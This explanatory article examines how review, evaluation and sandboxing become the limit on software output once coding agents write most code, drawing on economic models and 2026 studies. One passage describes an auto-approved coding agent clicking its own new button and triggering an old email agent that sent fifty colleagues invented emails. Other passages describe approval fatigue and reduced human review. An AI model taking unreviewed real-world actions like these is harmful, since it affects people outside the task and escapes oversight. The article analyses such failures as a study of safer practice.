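# How the bottleneck in software engineering shifts to evaluation and sandboxing when AI agents write the code

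## What does it mean to say that the bottleneck has moved?

Software development runs from planning through coding and testing to release, and for decades most engineers assumed that coding was the slow, expensive part. Since 2025, coding agents have taken over much of the coding. These are AI systems that edit files, run commands and tests, and propose finished changes with little human input. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known.

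Many engineers and researchers now say that the bottleneck in software engineering has moved. A bottleneck is the stage that limits the output of a whole process, so speeding up the other stages gains little. They argue that this stage used to be writing code, and that it is now checking whether the agents' code is right, building the tools to check it, and keeping the agents from doing damage while they work. They don't all mean the same thing when they say the bottleneck has moved, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

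### One change, from request to release

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's account of how it uses its own models, gives fixing a broken export button as a typical beginner's task. Before anyone can fix the button, someone has to decide what "working" means, including which file format to use, which users may export, and what should happen with a million rows of data. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. Most requests are far less precise, and whoever writes the code fills the gaps. Agents can do a fair amount of this. Anthropic reports that Claude can take a vaguely described problem and find its own method, provided a person supplies the goal. Whether users needed an export button in the first place is a separate question. Engineers call it validation when they check whether the specification describes what people need, and verification when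 they check whether the code meets the specification.

Next comes the writing. The agent reads the surrounding code, looks for the fault and edits the files, often within minutes.

A test is a small program that runs the project's code and compares its behaviour with what the test's author expects. For example, a test might export a table of three rows and check that the file contains three rows. A project's tests together are called its test suite. The agent then runs the suite, reads the failures, edits the code and tries again until every test passes. It can also write new tests, in which case the same system has written both the code and some of the tests that check it.

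When the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code base. Before the change goes in, another engineer reviews it and approves it, asks for corrections or rejects it. Review is meant to catch mistakes, but Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that team members also learn how their system fits together by reading each other's changes. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change before it can go in. The company estimates from past records that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

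Merging a change, which means accepting it into the shared code base, is a formality for a one-line fix but can be the worst part of a bigger change. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes what happened to Boonstra's team at Google Cloud when agents helped her build a feature so large that no single reviewer could grasp the pull request. The team split it up, but the first piece couldn't merge without the second, the second needed the third, and the third was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. Meanwhile, other developers were editing the same files. By the end of the week, the main version of the code no longer worked and nobody could test the product as a whole.

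Once the merged code is released, users run into the problems that tests and reviewers missed. Agents also help fix these problems. At Anthropic, for example, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the live problem, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. The company estimates that this would normally have taken a person two or three days.

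### How much of the work a person sees

AI coding tools differ most in how often a human looks at what they produce. Autocomplete suggests the next few words or lines, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion, so someone has at least glanced at all the code it adds. A supervised agent takes on a whole task while a person watches, approves its commands and reads the result. An autonomous agent works for hours from a goal or a plan, may hand parts of the job to other agents, and shows a person the outcome only at the end, if at all. In Anthropic's timeline, staff mostly copied short snippets from chatbots until 2025, then used agents that edit whole files, and now use agents that run code and delegate hours of work.

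The line between supervised and autonomous agents is blurrier than these descriptions suggest. Boonstra reports that developers who face a constant stream of small permission requests start to click "Approve" by reflex, which she calls approval fatigue. An agent supervised this way is effectively autonomous. Deliberate autonomy is also growing, though it isn't yet the norm even at the companies that build the models. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

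AI writes a much larger share of code than it used to. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI wrote 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers review the results.

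These numbers are easy to misread because they can change a great deal depending on what is counted. Anthropic's 80% is the share of lines merged to production. It excludes throwaway scripts and experiments, which is why the company's leaders have also quoted 90% or more. It probably understates Claude's share, because the attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people. When Anthropic's chief executive said earlier that AI wrote 90% of the code on many of the company's teams, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that this was true for a minority of teams and that the company-wide average for merged code was more like 50%.

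Figures from two AI developers also don't describe the whole industry. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, agents drafted 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). These percentages count proposed changes, including bad ones and ones that nobody merged. All these figures show that code has become easy to produce and plentiful. They don't show whether the software got better, or whether there is more of it that anyone wants.

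### Three different claims

The most common version of the claim is that human code review is now the slowest stage. Osmani explains that review used to keep up without anyone planning for it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent can now write a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph. Review has also become harder. A human author can explain the reasons for a change, but an agent's reasoning usually disappears once the code is written, so the reviewer has to infer the intention from the code.

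Companies that use agents heavily report this. Anthropic calls human code review "a new bottleneck", and Boonstra says the same of her team at Google. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publication LeadDev, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest single bottleneck in delivering software. That figure is not strong evidence, because a company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey and the respondents were giving opinions. In the same survey, 47% said that their organisations rely on agents to review the code those same agents wrote, so "review" in those organisations no longer means only a person reading the code.

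A second claim is that engineers' work shifts from writing programs to building the tests and evaluations that tell good programs from bad, and the environments in which both run. A test suite checks a program, whereas an evaluation suite measures an agent, using a set of tasks, environments to attempt them in, and graders that score the attempts. To learn whether an agent can be trusted to fix broken buttons, a team might collect fifty of them from old bug reports, give the agent a fresh copy of the code for each, and count how many it repairs without breaking something else. Engineers call the tools, documents, rules and checks around an agent its harness, and building one can be a large project in itself.

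Alenezi (2026), in *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems*, states this version most fully. He reviewed 23 studies and surveys and concluded that engineers are moving towards specifying, verifying and coordinating agents' work, and that verification now limits the pace. Much of that literature argues for what the profession ought to become, so it is weaker evidence about what engineers already do. There are real cases, though, such as an OpenAI team that has built a product without hand-written code. Osmani describes a solo developer, Kun Chen, who runs 20 to 30 agents at once, ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading the code. Chen puts his effort into detailed plans beforehand and an automated gate that checks each change before it merges. Osmani adds that Chen has no large team or ten-year-old system to look after, and that most readers shouldn't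 copy him. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found employees turning to "meta-work", which means monitoring their agents and building tools to see what they are doing. This is understandable, since reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week.

This second claim can be true when the claim about review is false. If automated checks are good enough, no change waits for a human reader, and the engineers spend their time improving the checks. The reverse is also possible, since a company can have a long review queue and never build anything to shorten it.

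The third claim is that isolating agents safely becomes a main engineering problem. Engineers usually do this with a sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent's code can read, change and contact. This claim has so far received less attention than the other two. Of the twelve studies that Alenezi picks out as representative, only one proposes sandboxing, as one safeguard among several. But the need for sandboxing follows fairly directly from the need for checking.

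### Why checking needs a sandbox

An agent that only suggests code poses little danger, because somebody has to copy the code out and run it, and that person can read it first. An agent that checks its own work has to run the code before any reviewer has seen it. Unreviewed code can do whatever the machine it runs on permits, including deleting files, reading passwords and contacting other systems. The ability to run code also makes agents so productive. Anthropic's figures for code per engineer were flat for four years and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only proposing it.

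Boonstra gives a small, embarrassing example. She asked a coding agent to create a button in an application her team was developing. The agent had a browser to test its work and was running in a mode that approves every action automatically, so it clicked the button after making it. The button was meant for an agent that sends email. Boonstra hadn't specified an address to connect to, and the coding agent connected to an old, abandoned version of the email agent, which had no safeguards and sent fifty colleagues emails full of invented content.

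A careful tester would click a new button to see whether it works, but this test ran in a place where a click had real consequences. Boonstra's team responded by adding a system that checks permissions before an agent uses any tool, replacing names and email addresses in its templates with placeholders, and finally removing the old agents.

Cutting off the agent's access to email would also have prevented the accident, but then the agent could not have found out whether the button worked. To make the test both safe and useful, somebody has to build a fake mail server that accepts messages but doesn't deliver them. Databases, payment systems and anything else the program touches need similar stand-ins. A good sandbox is therefore often a good test environment, and building either one produces much of the other.

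### What would count against the claim

The clearest evidence against the claim that the bottleneck has moved to checking would be output that rises as fast as code. Output here means working features that people use, not lines or pull requests, which agents have made easy to produce. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If a firm merged eight times the code and delivered eight times the useful software, with no more failures than before, then checking was not holding it back. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that output grew less than code across 718 firms and, in the case of agents, traced the shortfall to code review. A shortfall alone would not show that checking is the bottleneck, because something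 else could cause it.

The claim would also fail if checking code became easier as fast as writing it did. This could happen, because the models that write code can also read it. Anthropic estimates that an automated reviewer would have caught a third of the bugs behind past incidents. That estimate supports either side, since very good engineers had let those bugs through, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two thirds. Evidence that checking had kept up would be that the time from pull request to merge and the rate of failures after release both hold steady while the number of changes multiplies. Both are needed because any team can merge changes quickly by approving them without proper checks.

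Isolation would stop being a main engineering problem if engineers could install a reliable sandbox once and forget about it. Web browsers already run code from strangers constantly, and few web developers have to think about how the browser contains it.

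## Why would cheaper code make checking the limit?

### Amdahl's law

Making one stage of a process faster helps only in proportion to the time that the stage used to take. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers with many processors in 1967, and engineers now apply Amdahl's law to all kinds of work. If a stage takes up a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes this many times as fast:

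1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose writing code is 30% of the work of delivering a feature. An agent that writes twice as fast makes delivery 1.18 times as fast, and one that writes ten times as fast makes it 1.37 times as fast. Even if writing took no time at all, the other 70% would remain, so delivery could be at most 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast unless some of that other work got shorter too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic regards its shortage of human review as a textbook example of this limit, known as Amdahl's law.

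Checking is only part of the remaining 70%, which also includes deciding what to build, waiting for other teams and releasing the product. Any of these could be the slow part, and the law doesn't show which one is. The calculation also assumes that the other stages take as long as before, which may overstate the speedup from agents. If review used to take 20% of the time and now takes twice as long because nobody can explain the agent's code, the total falls only from 100 hours to 90, and delivery is 1.11 times as fast.

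### A model of code piling up

Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes. Agents also change how much code there is, so a model of their effect has to cover what happens when code arrives faster than people can deal with it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) model software production as a stack of six layers, each built from the one before: lines of code, files, commits (recorded sets of related edits), pull requests, projects and releases. Above the bottom layer, each layer's output depends on the output of the layer below and on the work done in the layer itself, such as reviewing, coordinating and making design decisions.

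That effort can come from a developer or from an AI tool. When an agent does the work and a person reviews it, the amount that counts is

min(a, φh)

which means whichever of the two quantities is smaller. Here a is the agent's output at that layer, h is the time people spend reviewing it, and φ (phi) is how much output they can review per hour. If a reviewer can get through three pull requests an hour and has four hours, φh is 12. An agent that drafts 40 pull requests that day contributes 12, and a faster agent that drafts 400 also contributes 12.

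The next question is how much a layer gains when more arrives from below. Suppose that AI multiplies the output of one layer by A, while effort at the next layer stays the same. Demirer and colleagues show that output at the next layer is then multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Two numbers determine the result. θ (theta) measures how heavily a layer depends on the output of the layer below. If θ is 0.5, 1% more code raises the next layer's output by about 0.5%. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is 0, extra units of one input are useless without more of the other, as with bicycle frames and wheels. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

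With complements there is a ceiling. As A grows without limit, the multiplier approaches

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

which is a finite number. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling, and enough extra code can raise output as far as anyone likes. Amdahl's law turns up here as a special case. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula for the multiplier becomes 1/((1 − θ) + θ/A), which is Amdahl's formula with θ in place of p.

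### A worked example

This example uses σ = 0.25, the value that best fitted the paper's GitHub data, and θ = 0.5, chosen only for illustration. Then ρ = −3, so A^ρ is 1/A³. Doubling the code shrinks the first term from 0.5 to 0.5/8 = 0.0625. Adding the other 0.5 gives 0.5625, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.21. With unlimited code the first term disappears, leaving 0.5, which gives 1.26 when raised to the same power.

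Review capacity can change too. If it is multiplied by R, the second term becomes (1 − θ)R^ρ, which gives these results:

| Code from below | Review capacity | Output of the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| doubled | unchanged | 1.21 times |
| ten times as much | unchanged | 1.26 times |
| unlimited | unchanged | 1.26 times |
| unchanged | doubled | 1.21 times |
| doubled | doubled | 2 times |
| unlimited | doubled | 2.52 times |

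Ten times as much code already gets almost all of the possible gain. Doubling review capacity adds 21% to output before the agents arrive, but once code is unlimited, it doubles output from 1.26 to 2.52 because checking has become the bottleneck.

The gain shrinks further as it moves up the stack. With the same numbers at every layer, unlimited code raises output by 26% one layer up, 10% two layers up, 5% three layers up and about 1% at releases, five layers up. These figures are sensitive to θ. The paper's best fit was about 0.75, which gives a gain of 59% one layer up and 9% at releases. With either value, a tool that helps a little with a late stage can do more for the final product than one that helps a lot but only with writing code. Autocomplete enters at the bottom of the stack, while an autonomous agent that drafts its own pull requests enters at the fourth layer, so its gain has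 only two more layers to pass through.

Anything that makes reviewers faster raises φ, and in the model doubling φ has the same effect as doubling the number of reviewers. Full automation is the case in which φ grows without limit. Then min(a, φh) equals a, so all of the agent's output counts and the layer no longer needs human review. Tasks whose results a machine can check come closest to this. When one layer is fully automated, the ceiling moves to the next layer that still depends on people, and it disappears only when no such layers are left.

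### Why checking might stay expensive

None of this explains why φ should rise more slowly than the supply of code. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a reason. They give every task two costs. The cost of automating it is

complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

and the cost of verifying the result is

verifier's wage × time until mistakes show / verifier's experience

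The cost of automating falls quickly because computing power grows quickly, but the cost of verifying depends only on people and time. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, while a security hole can go unnoticed for years. Catalini and his co-authors count that wait as a cost because somebody is responsible for the outcome until it is known. An expert can often foresee a failure without waiting for it, but experts are expensive. If their wages rise faster than their speed, hiring better reviewers makes each check cost more.

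A firm will automate a task when an agent is cheaper than a worker, but it can afford to verify the result only when verification costs less than it is worth. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are worth automating but too expensive to verify the "runaway risk zone". They expect this zone to grow, partly because experience may become scarcer. Junior engineers learn to judge code by writing a lot of routine code, which is the work agents take over first. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* cites research reporting a fall of around 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI.

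This argument is weaker than the formulas make it look. They mostly build in the conclusion by assuming that computing power lowers the cost of writing code but not the cost of checking it. If AI systems can review code well, computing power belongs in both formulas. Catalini and his co-authors reply that AI checking AI creates false confidence, because the two systems are likely to share blind spots. The model can't settle how far that is true, because it is an empirical question.

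The paper's definition of verification also makes verification look slow and expensive. Once a check becomes something a machine can measure, such as a unit test, which covers one small piece of a program, the paper counts it as execution instead. Verification is then only the checking that machines can't yet do. The important question for software is how much of the checking can be turned into tests, and how quickly.

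### What if people move to the later stages?

Demirer and his co-authors hold effort at the later layers fixed, which they call "a significant simplification", because the version in which developers choose how to spend their time has no neat solution.

A developer who spent half the week writing code, and no longer has to, can spend the whole week on review. That doubles review capacity and raises the ceiling in the worked example from 1.26 to 2.52. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a formula in which researchers divide their time between coding and everything else as productively as they can. With σ at 0.25 and half of the original time spent on coding, the formula also gives a ceiling of 2.52. Amdahl's law implicitly assumes that saved time is reused too, since the time saved on one feature goes into the next.

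Other economists' models also let labour move. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb give each worker a fixed amount of time, and when a machine takes over some tasks, the worker spends all of that time on the remaining ones. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the whole economy, the faster people shift to work that AI can't do, the weaker the bottleneck is.

In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises firms to make this shift by putting more resources into merging, releasing and maintaining software, either by retraining developers or by hiring. The arithmetic assumes that an hour of review can replace an hour of writing, but often it can't. A developer who has just stopped writing routine code may not know the system well enough to find the flaw in someone else's change. Even with perfect retraining, moving existing developers can add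 only so much review capacity, because eventually all of them are already reviewing.

### Are code and review really complements?

The ceiling exists only if σ is below 1, and its height depends heavily on how far below 1 σ is. Suppose code increases eightfold, as it did per engineer at Anthropic, while θ is 0.5 and effort at the next layer stays fixed. Output at that layer rises to 1.26 times its earlier level if σ is 0.25, 1.78 times if σ is 0.5, and 2.83 times if σ is 1.

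Kwa uses the eightfold increase to argue that σ is at least 0.5 for Anthropic's researchers, because people wouldn't produce so much code if they couldn't use it. If coding and other research were perfect complements, and coding took half of researchers' time before AI, they would have no reason to more than double their code, because the rest of their work could at most double. At σ = 0.3, they would have to code about 114 times as fast while spending only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. At σ = 0.5, the model implies that work other than coding grew from 50% to 83% of their time, and that each researcher became 2.75 times as productive. Much of that gain comes from shifting time from coding to other work, since the figure would have been 1.78 without the shift.

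This depends on the extra code being worth writing. A commenter on the forum version of Kwa's note pointed out that the limit of double the code seems to assume that no code is wasted. When code costs almost nothing, people may produce a lot of code that adds little, and Kwa accepts that agents' code may also be wordier than human code. Others at METR disagree with the note's assumptions and conclusion. The note doesn't directly contradict the estimate of 0.25, because it compares coding with all other research work rather than with the next layer of software production.

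Code can sometimes replace review, most obviously when the extra code is tests. Unlike more feature code, good tests might help the person who has to review the work.

### Does more code always need more review?

The term min(a, φh) makes review time proportional to the agent's output: twice as many pull requests need twice as many hours. In a separate model, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, drop this assumption. They let AI carry out several steps in a row while a person checks only the final result. If a check takes time t and the AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected checking time is

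t / (q₁ × q₂ × …)

because the person sends the work back until it is right. A longer chain adds no new checks, only more failed attempts.

In their example, a person needs 25 units of time to do the first step by hand and 6 to do the second. The AI succeeds at the three steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking the final result takes 4 units. If the person does the first two steps and gives only the third to the AI, the expected time is 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4 units. If the AI does all three, the expected time is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 units. Letting the AI try about four times is faster than doing the first two steps by hand, even though the AI usually fails at the second step.

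So checking need not grow in line with the amount of code, provided the person checking can recognise a failure from the final result alone. They can realistically do this when an export button produces an empty file, but it is much harder when the button produces the right file and also lets the wrong people download it.

### What if unreviewed code ships anyway?

In the layered model, agents' output beyond what people can review is worth nothing, but companies can ship it unreviewed, and Murray writes that they often do. Some unreviewed code is useful, such as a script that someone runs once and throws away, but some does more harm than good. Catalini and colleagues argue that unverified output uses up resources and builds up hidden risk, and that firms will deploy it anyway because they keep the gains while much of the harm falls on others.

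If they are right, a shortage of review limits how much of a company's software anyone has good reason to trust, but not necessarily how much the company ships.

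## Do the data show that the bottleneck has moved?

Three large studies from 2026 tracked what happened to agents' code after it was written. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, and Chen and Stratton, at Harvard, compared several hundred firms. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a single company that was trying to double its output. All three found that AI tools increased the amount of code people produce. It is less clear how much finished work resulted, partly because each study counted something different.

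### METR's trial in 2025

A year earlier, researchers still disagreed about whether AI made programmers faster. METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI. ITPro's *Think AI coding tools are speeding up work?* reports that they had expected AI to make them 24% faster and still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. They accepted less than 44% of the code the AI generated and spent about 9% of their time reviewing it or cleaning it up.

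Tools have changed so much since the trial that its 19% figure is of little use for judging agents in late 2026. Dubach reports in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools* that METR's later estimates could not reliably establish how large the gains had become. The trial is still a good reason to distrust programmers' impressions of their own productivity, including their survey answers, and to prefer records of what they produced.

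### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub activity from 2022 to 2026 with Microsoft's internal records of when each developer first used autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because a match from the same year might have been using AI privately, which would have hidden part of the effect.

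People often take up a new tool just as they start a busy project, so a burst of activity after adoption may have little to do with the tool. To guard against this, the researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI. They also checked that adopters and their matches followed similar trends beforehand. But because the matches come from a year earlier, the estimate can include the effects of anything else that changed on GitHub during that year.

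Together, the three kinds of tool led developers to produce 17.3 times as many lines of code, touch 3.9 times as many files, and make 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests. Developers worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. Autocomplete alone raised lines of code by 228% but releases by only 10%.

The biggest drop, from 17.3 to 3.9, comes before a reviewer would normally see anything, so it is weak evidence that code is piling up in front of reviewers. Much of the extra code seems to be bulk, such as longer files and wordier solutions. Review could explain some of the later drop from 2.5 times the pull requests to 1.3 times the releases. Release schedules could too, since a team that publishes once a month may put more into each release. One-person projects may also have no second person to review the code.

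None of the six counts measures review directly. The elasticity of 0.25 isn't independent evidence that the bottleneck has moved, because it comes from fitting the layered model to the same pattern of shrinking gains. The model would attribute that pattern to a shortage of human effort at the later layers, whatever the actual cause.

The researchers also looked at whether people used the extra software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more mildly on Google Play, but it has barely changed on SourceForge, a software download site. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. A larger share of new apps also failed to find even a modest audience, and faster review wouldn't help if people don't want them.

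These results leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use or sell to other companies. Changes to that software are also the most likely to need a colleague's approval.

### Finished work at hundreds of firms

Chen and Stratton got their data from Jellyfish, whose analytics platform shows firms what their engineering teams are doing. The platform links GitHub activity with calendars and with Jira, a program for tracking tasks. Jira calls a task an issue, and an issue counts as resolved once its code is in use. Resolved issues are therefore a much better measure of finished work than pull requests.

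The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could use a method called staggered difference-in-differences. If pull requests rise by 30% at firms that have just adopted agents and by 10% over the same months at firms that haven't, they attribute the difference to the agents. This works only if pull requests would have grown at similar rates in both groups without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others for reasons that have little to do with growth. But firms that rushed to adopt agents may have been changing other things too.

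The paper has several versions. The August version covers 718 firms up to March 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the results of the November version, which covers 655 firms up to August 2026.

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | no significant change, 12% at most | +13.7%, borderline |

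The August version showed that agents had produced more code but no measurable increase in finished work. The newer version estimates that finished work increased by 13.7%, which is above the highest plausible figure in the August version. Agents may have improved in the extra five months, or firms may have learned to use them better, but the set of firms also changed, so the two versions aren't strictly comparable. In both versions, finished work grew much less than code.

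Bigger tasks don't seem to explain the gap. Chen and Stratton tested whether each resolved issue represented more work by training a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and the average predicted time didn't change.

According to Woodruff, the November version also found that the time from submitting a pull request to getting it approved rose by 56.1% after firms adopted agents. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Reviewers also left 38.6% more comments on each change. This is the strongest evidence in any of the three studies that code review is holding up finished work, because it measures the delay at review directly instead of inferring it from a shortfall at the end of the process.

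Firms had already moved people towards review, the slow stage. The paper estimates that labour spent writing code fell by 22.7%, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Review still got slower, perhaps partly because reviewers aren't interchangeable. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing.

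Chen and Stratton use their model to project that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 and then level off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Because the model is built so that review can limit output, these projections show how much the pace of review would matter if the model is right, but they aren't evidence that it is.

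Other things may have absorbed some of the extra code. In writing about a preliminary version of the study, Jellyfish suggested that engineers were spending the time they saved on testing and cleaning up old code, and that cautious firms were keeping AI away from their most important features. It also said that pull requests were moving faster at the time, even though firms weren't shipping significantly more features. If so, slow review can't explain the whole history of the shortfall. But the study found that the older AI assistants raised the number of pull requests by only about 5%, too little to distinguish from chance, so there was little gain to lose.

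### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months by using AI. The company, which He and colleagues don't name, sells a customer support platform and has several hundred engineers. It put no limit on their spending on AI tools.

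The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

How much of the doubling came from AI is less certain. A study by He and colleagues used a method similar to Chen and Stratton's, but followed individual developers instead of firms. It compared the change in each developer's output after they first used AI with the trend among their colleagues. On the study's preferred estimate, AI had made developers 1.46 times as productive by April 2026, measured in pull requests. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using the tools, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods put the average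 gain at about 14% and 18%, though the 18% estimate wasn't statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the busiest tended to start first.

Pull requests got larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces, as they might to meet a manager's target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests. New features grew slightly faster than pull requests overall, so developers weren't raising the count with routine updates. They probably did more work, but these checks don't measure how much it was worth.

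The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because the company had more active developers. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company coped mainly by having people review less.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
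| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The records don't show whether reviewers read those changes carefully, or at all. Late in the period, the company began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

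Delays followed the same pattern. The slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours at the worst point in 2025, and that threshold then fell. For pull requests that received a human review with comments, the threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. This kind of review has not returned to its earlier speed, and the overall figure improved because fewer pull requests received it.

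Agents may not be the only reason reviews became less thorough. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same thing happened in repositories with no agent activity, so Awan concludes that this was a wider trend. Those repositories may not be a clean comparison, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace in them. Demirer and his co-authors avoided this problem by choosing their matches from a year earlier.

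### Did more bugs get through?

If people were approving code they hadn't read properly, more of it would probably fail. Engineers can undo a bad change with another one, called a revert. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, but pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times on the same measure.

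The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. In the week after an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to fix a bug in the same repository than in the week after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to add a new feature, so the increase in bug fixes mostly reflects developers doing more work overall.

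Surprisingly, the company tripled its volume and cut back on human review without a jump in the failures that people notice quickly. Code review was a bottleneck there only while the company required people to do it. This suggests that much of the old review hadn't been preventing such failures and, if so, losing it did the company little harm.

That conclusion calls for caution because revert counts don't capture undiscovered security holes or code that works today but will be hard to change next year. Teams may also be reverting less often because an agent can write a repair in minutes, which gives them less reason to undo the whole change. Bug fixes grew to 2.6 times their earlier number, while features grew to 2.1 times. The researchers had no access to the company's list of reported problems, so they couldn't tell whether agents were clearing up old bugs or people were repairing new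 ones.

Woodruff reports that bug reports per developer didn't change significantly at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study, where review became slower and more thorough. The estimate was slightly negative. Neither study found a rise in visible failures, even though the firms in the two studies had dealt with the extra code in nearly opposite ways. Neither study had data on outages.

Osmani cites much more alarming figures from a report by Faros. In that report, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, the defect rate per developer rose from 9% to 54%, and median review time rose by 441.5%, about eight times the increase in Chen and Stratton's data. Osmani warns that Faros sells products in this market. The two academic studies compare adopters with people or firms that hadn't adopted the tools, and they deserve more weight.

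### Why did one study find a doubling and another almost nothing?

The doubled output at one company was measured in pull requests, while the small gain in finished work at hundreds of firms was measured in resolved issues. That difference explains most of the contrast between the two results. He and colleagues had no data on issues or releases, and might have found a much smaller gain in finished work if they had. In Chen and Stratton's November figures, resolved issues rose a little over a third as much as pull requests. At the same ratio, a company that doubled its pull requests would finish about 40% more issues. This is only a rough illustration, but it shows that both results could be true of the same company.

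On pull requests alone, the studies found fairly similar gains, 46% for people who use AI and 35.7% for whole firms, where some engineers hardly use it. Chen and Stratton say that including such engineers is the likely reason their estimates are lower than those of other studies.

The company with the target also had the unusual advantages of unlimited tools, a public goal and many new code repositories. The average gain from adopting AI was 44% in repositories created since 2022 but 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers on mature projects. The gains also took about nine months to build up, so a study that includes many firms in their first few months with agents will find smaller gains.

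The two studies also differ in how firms handled review. Most of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data kept people in charge of it and accepted longer waits, whereas this company merged more changes without human review. Skipping human review raises the number of merged pull requests almost by definition, but whether it also produces more useful software depends on what human reviewers would have caught.

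### More code, worse code or stricter rules?

A pull request now takes longer to review, for several possible reasons that call for different remedies. The simplest is that reviewers have more to read, so each change waits longer. This must be part of the explanation, since the number of pull requests rose by over a third at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study and tripled at the company with the target.

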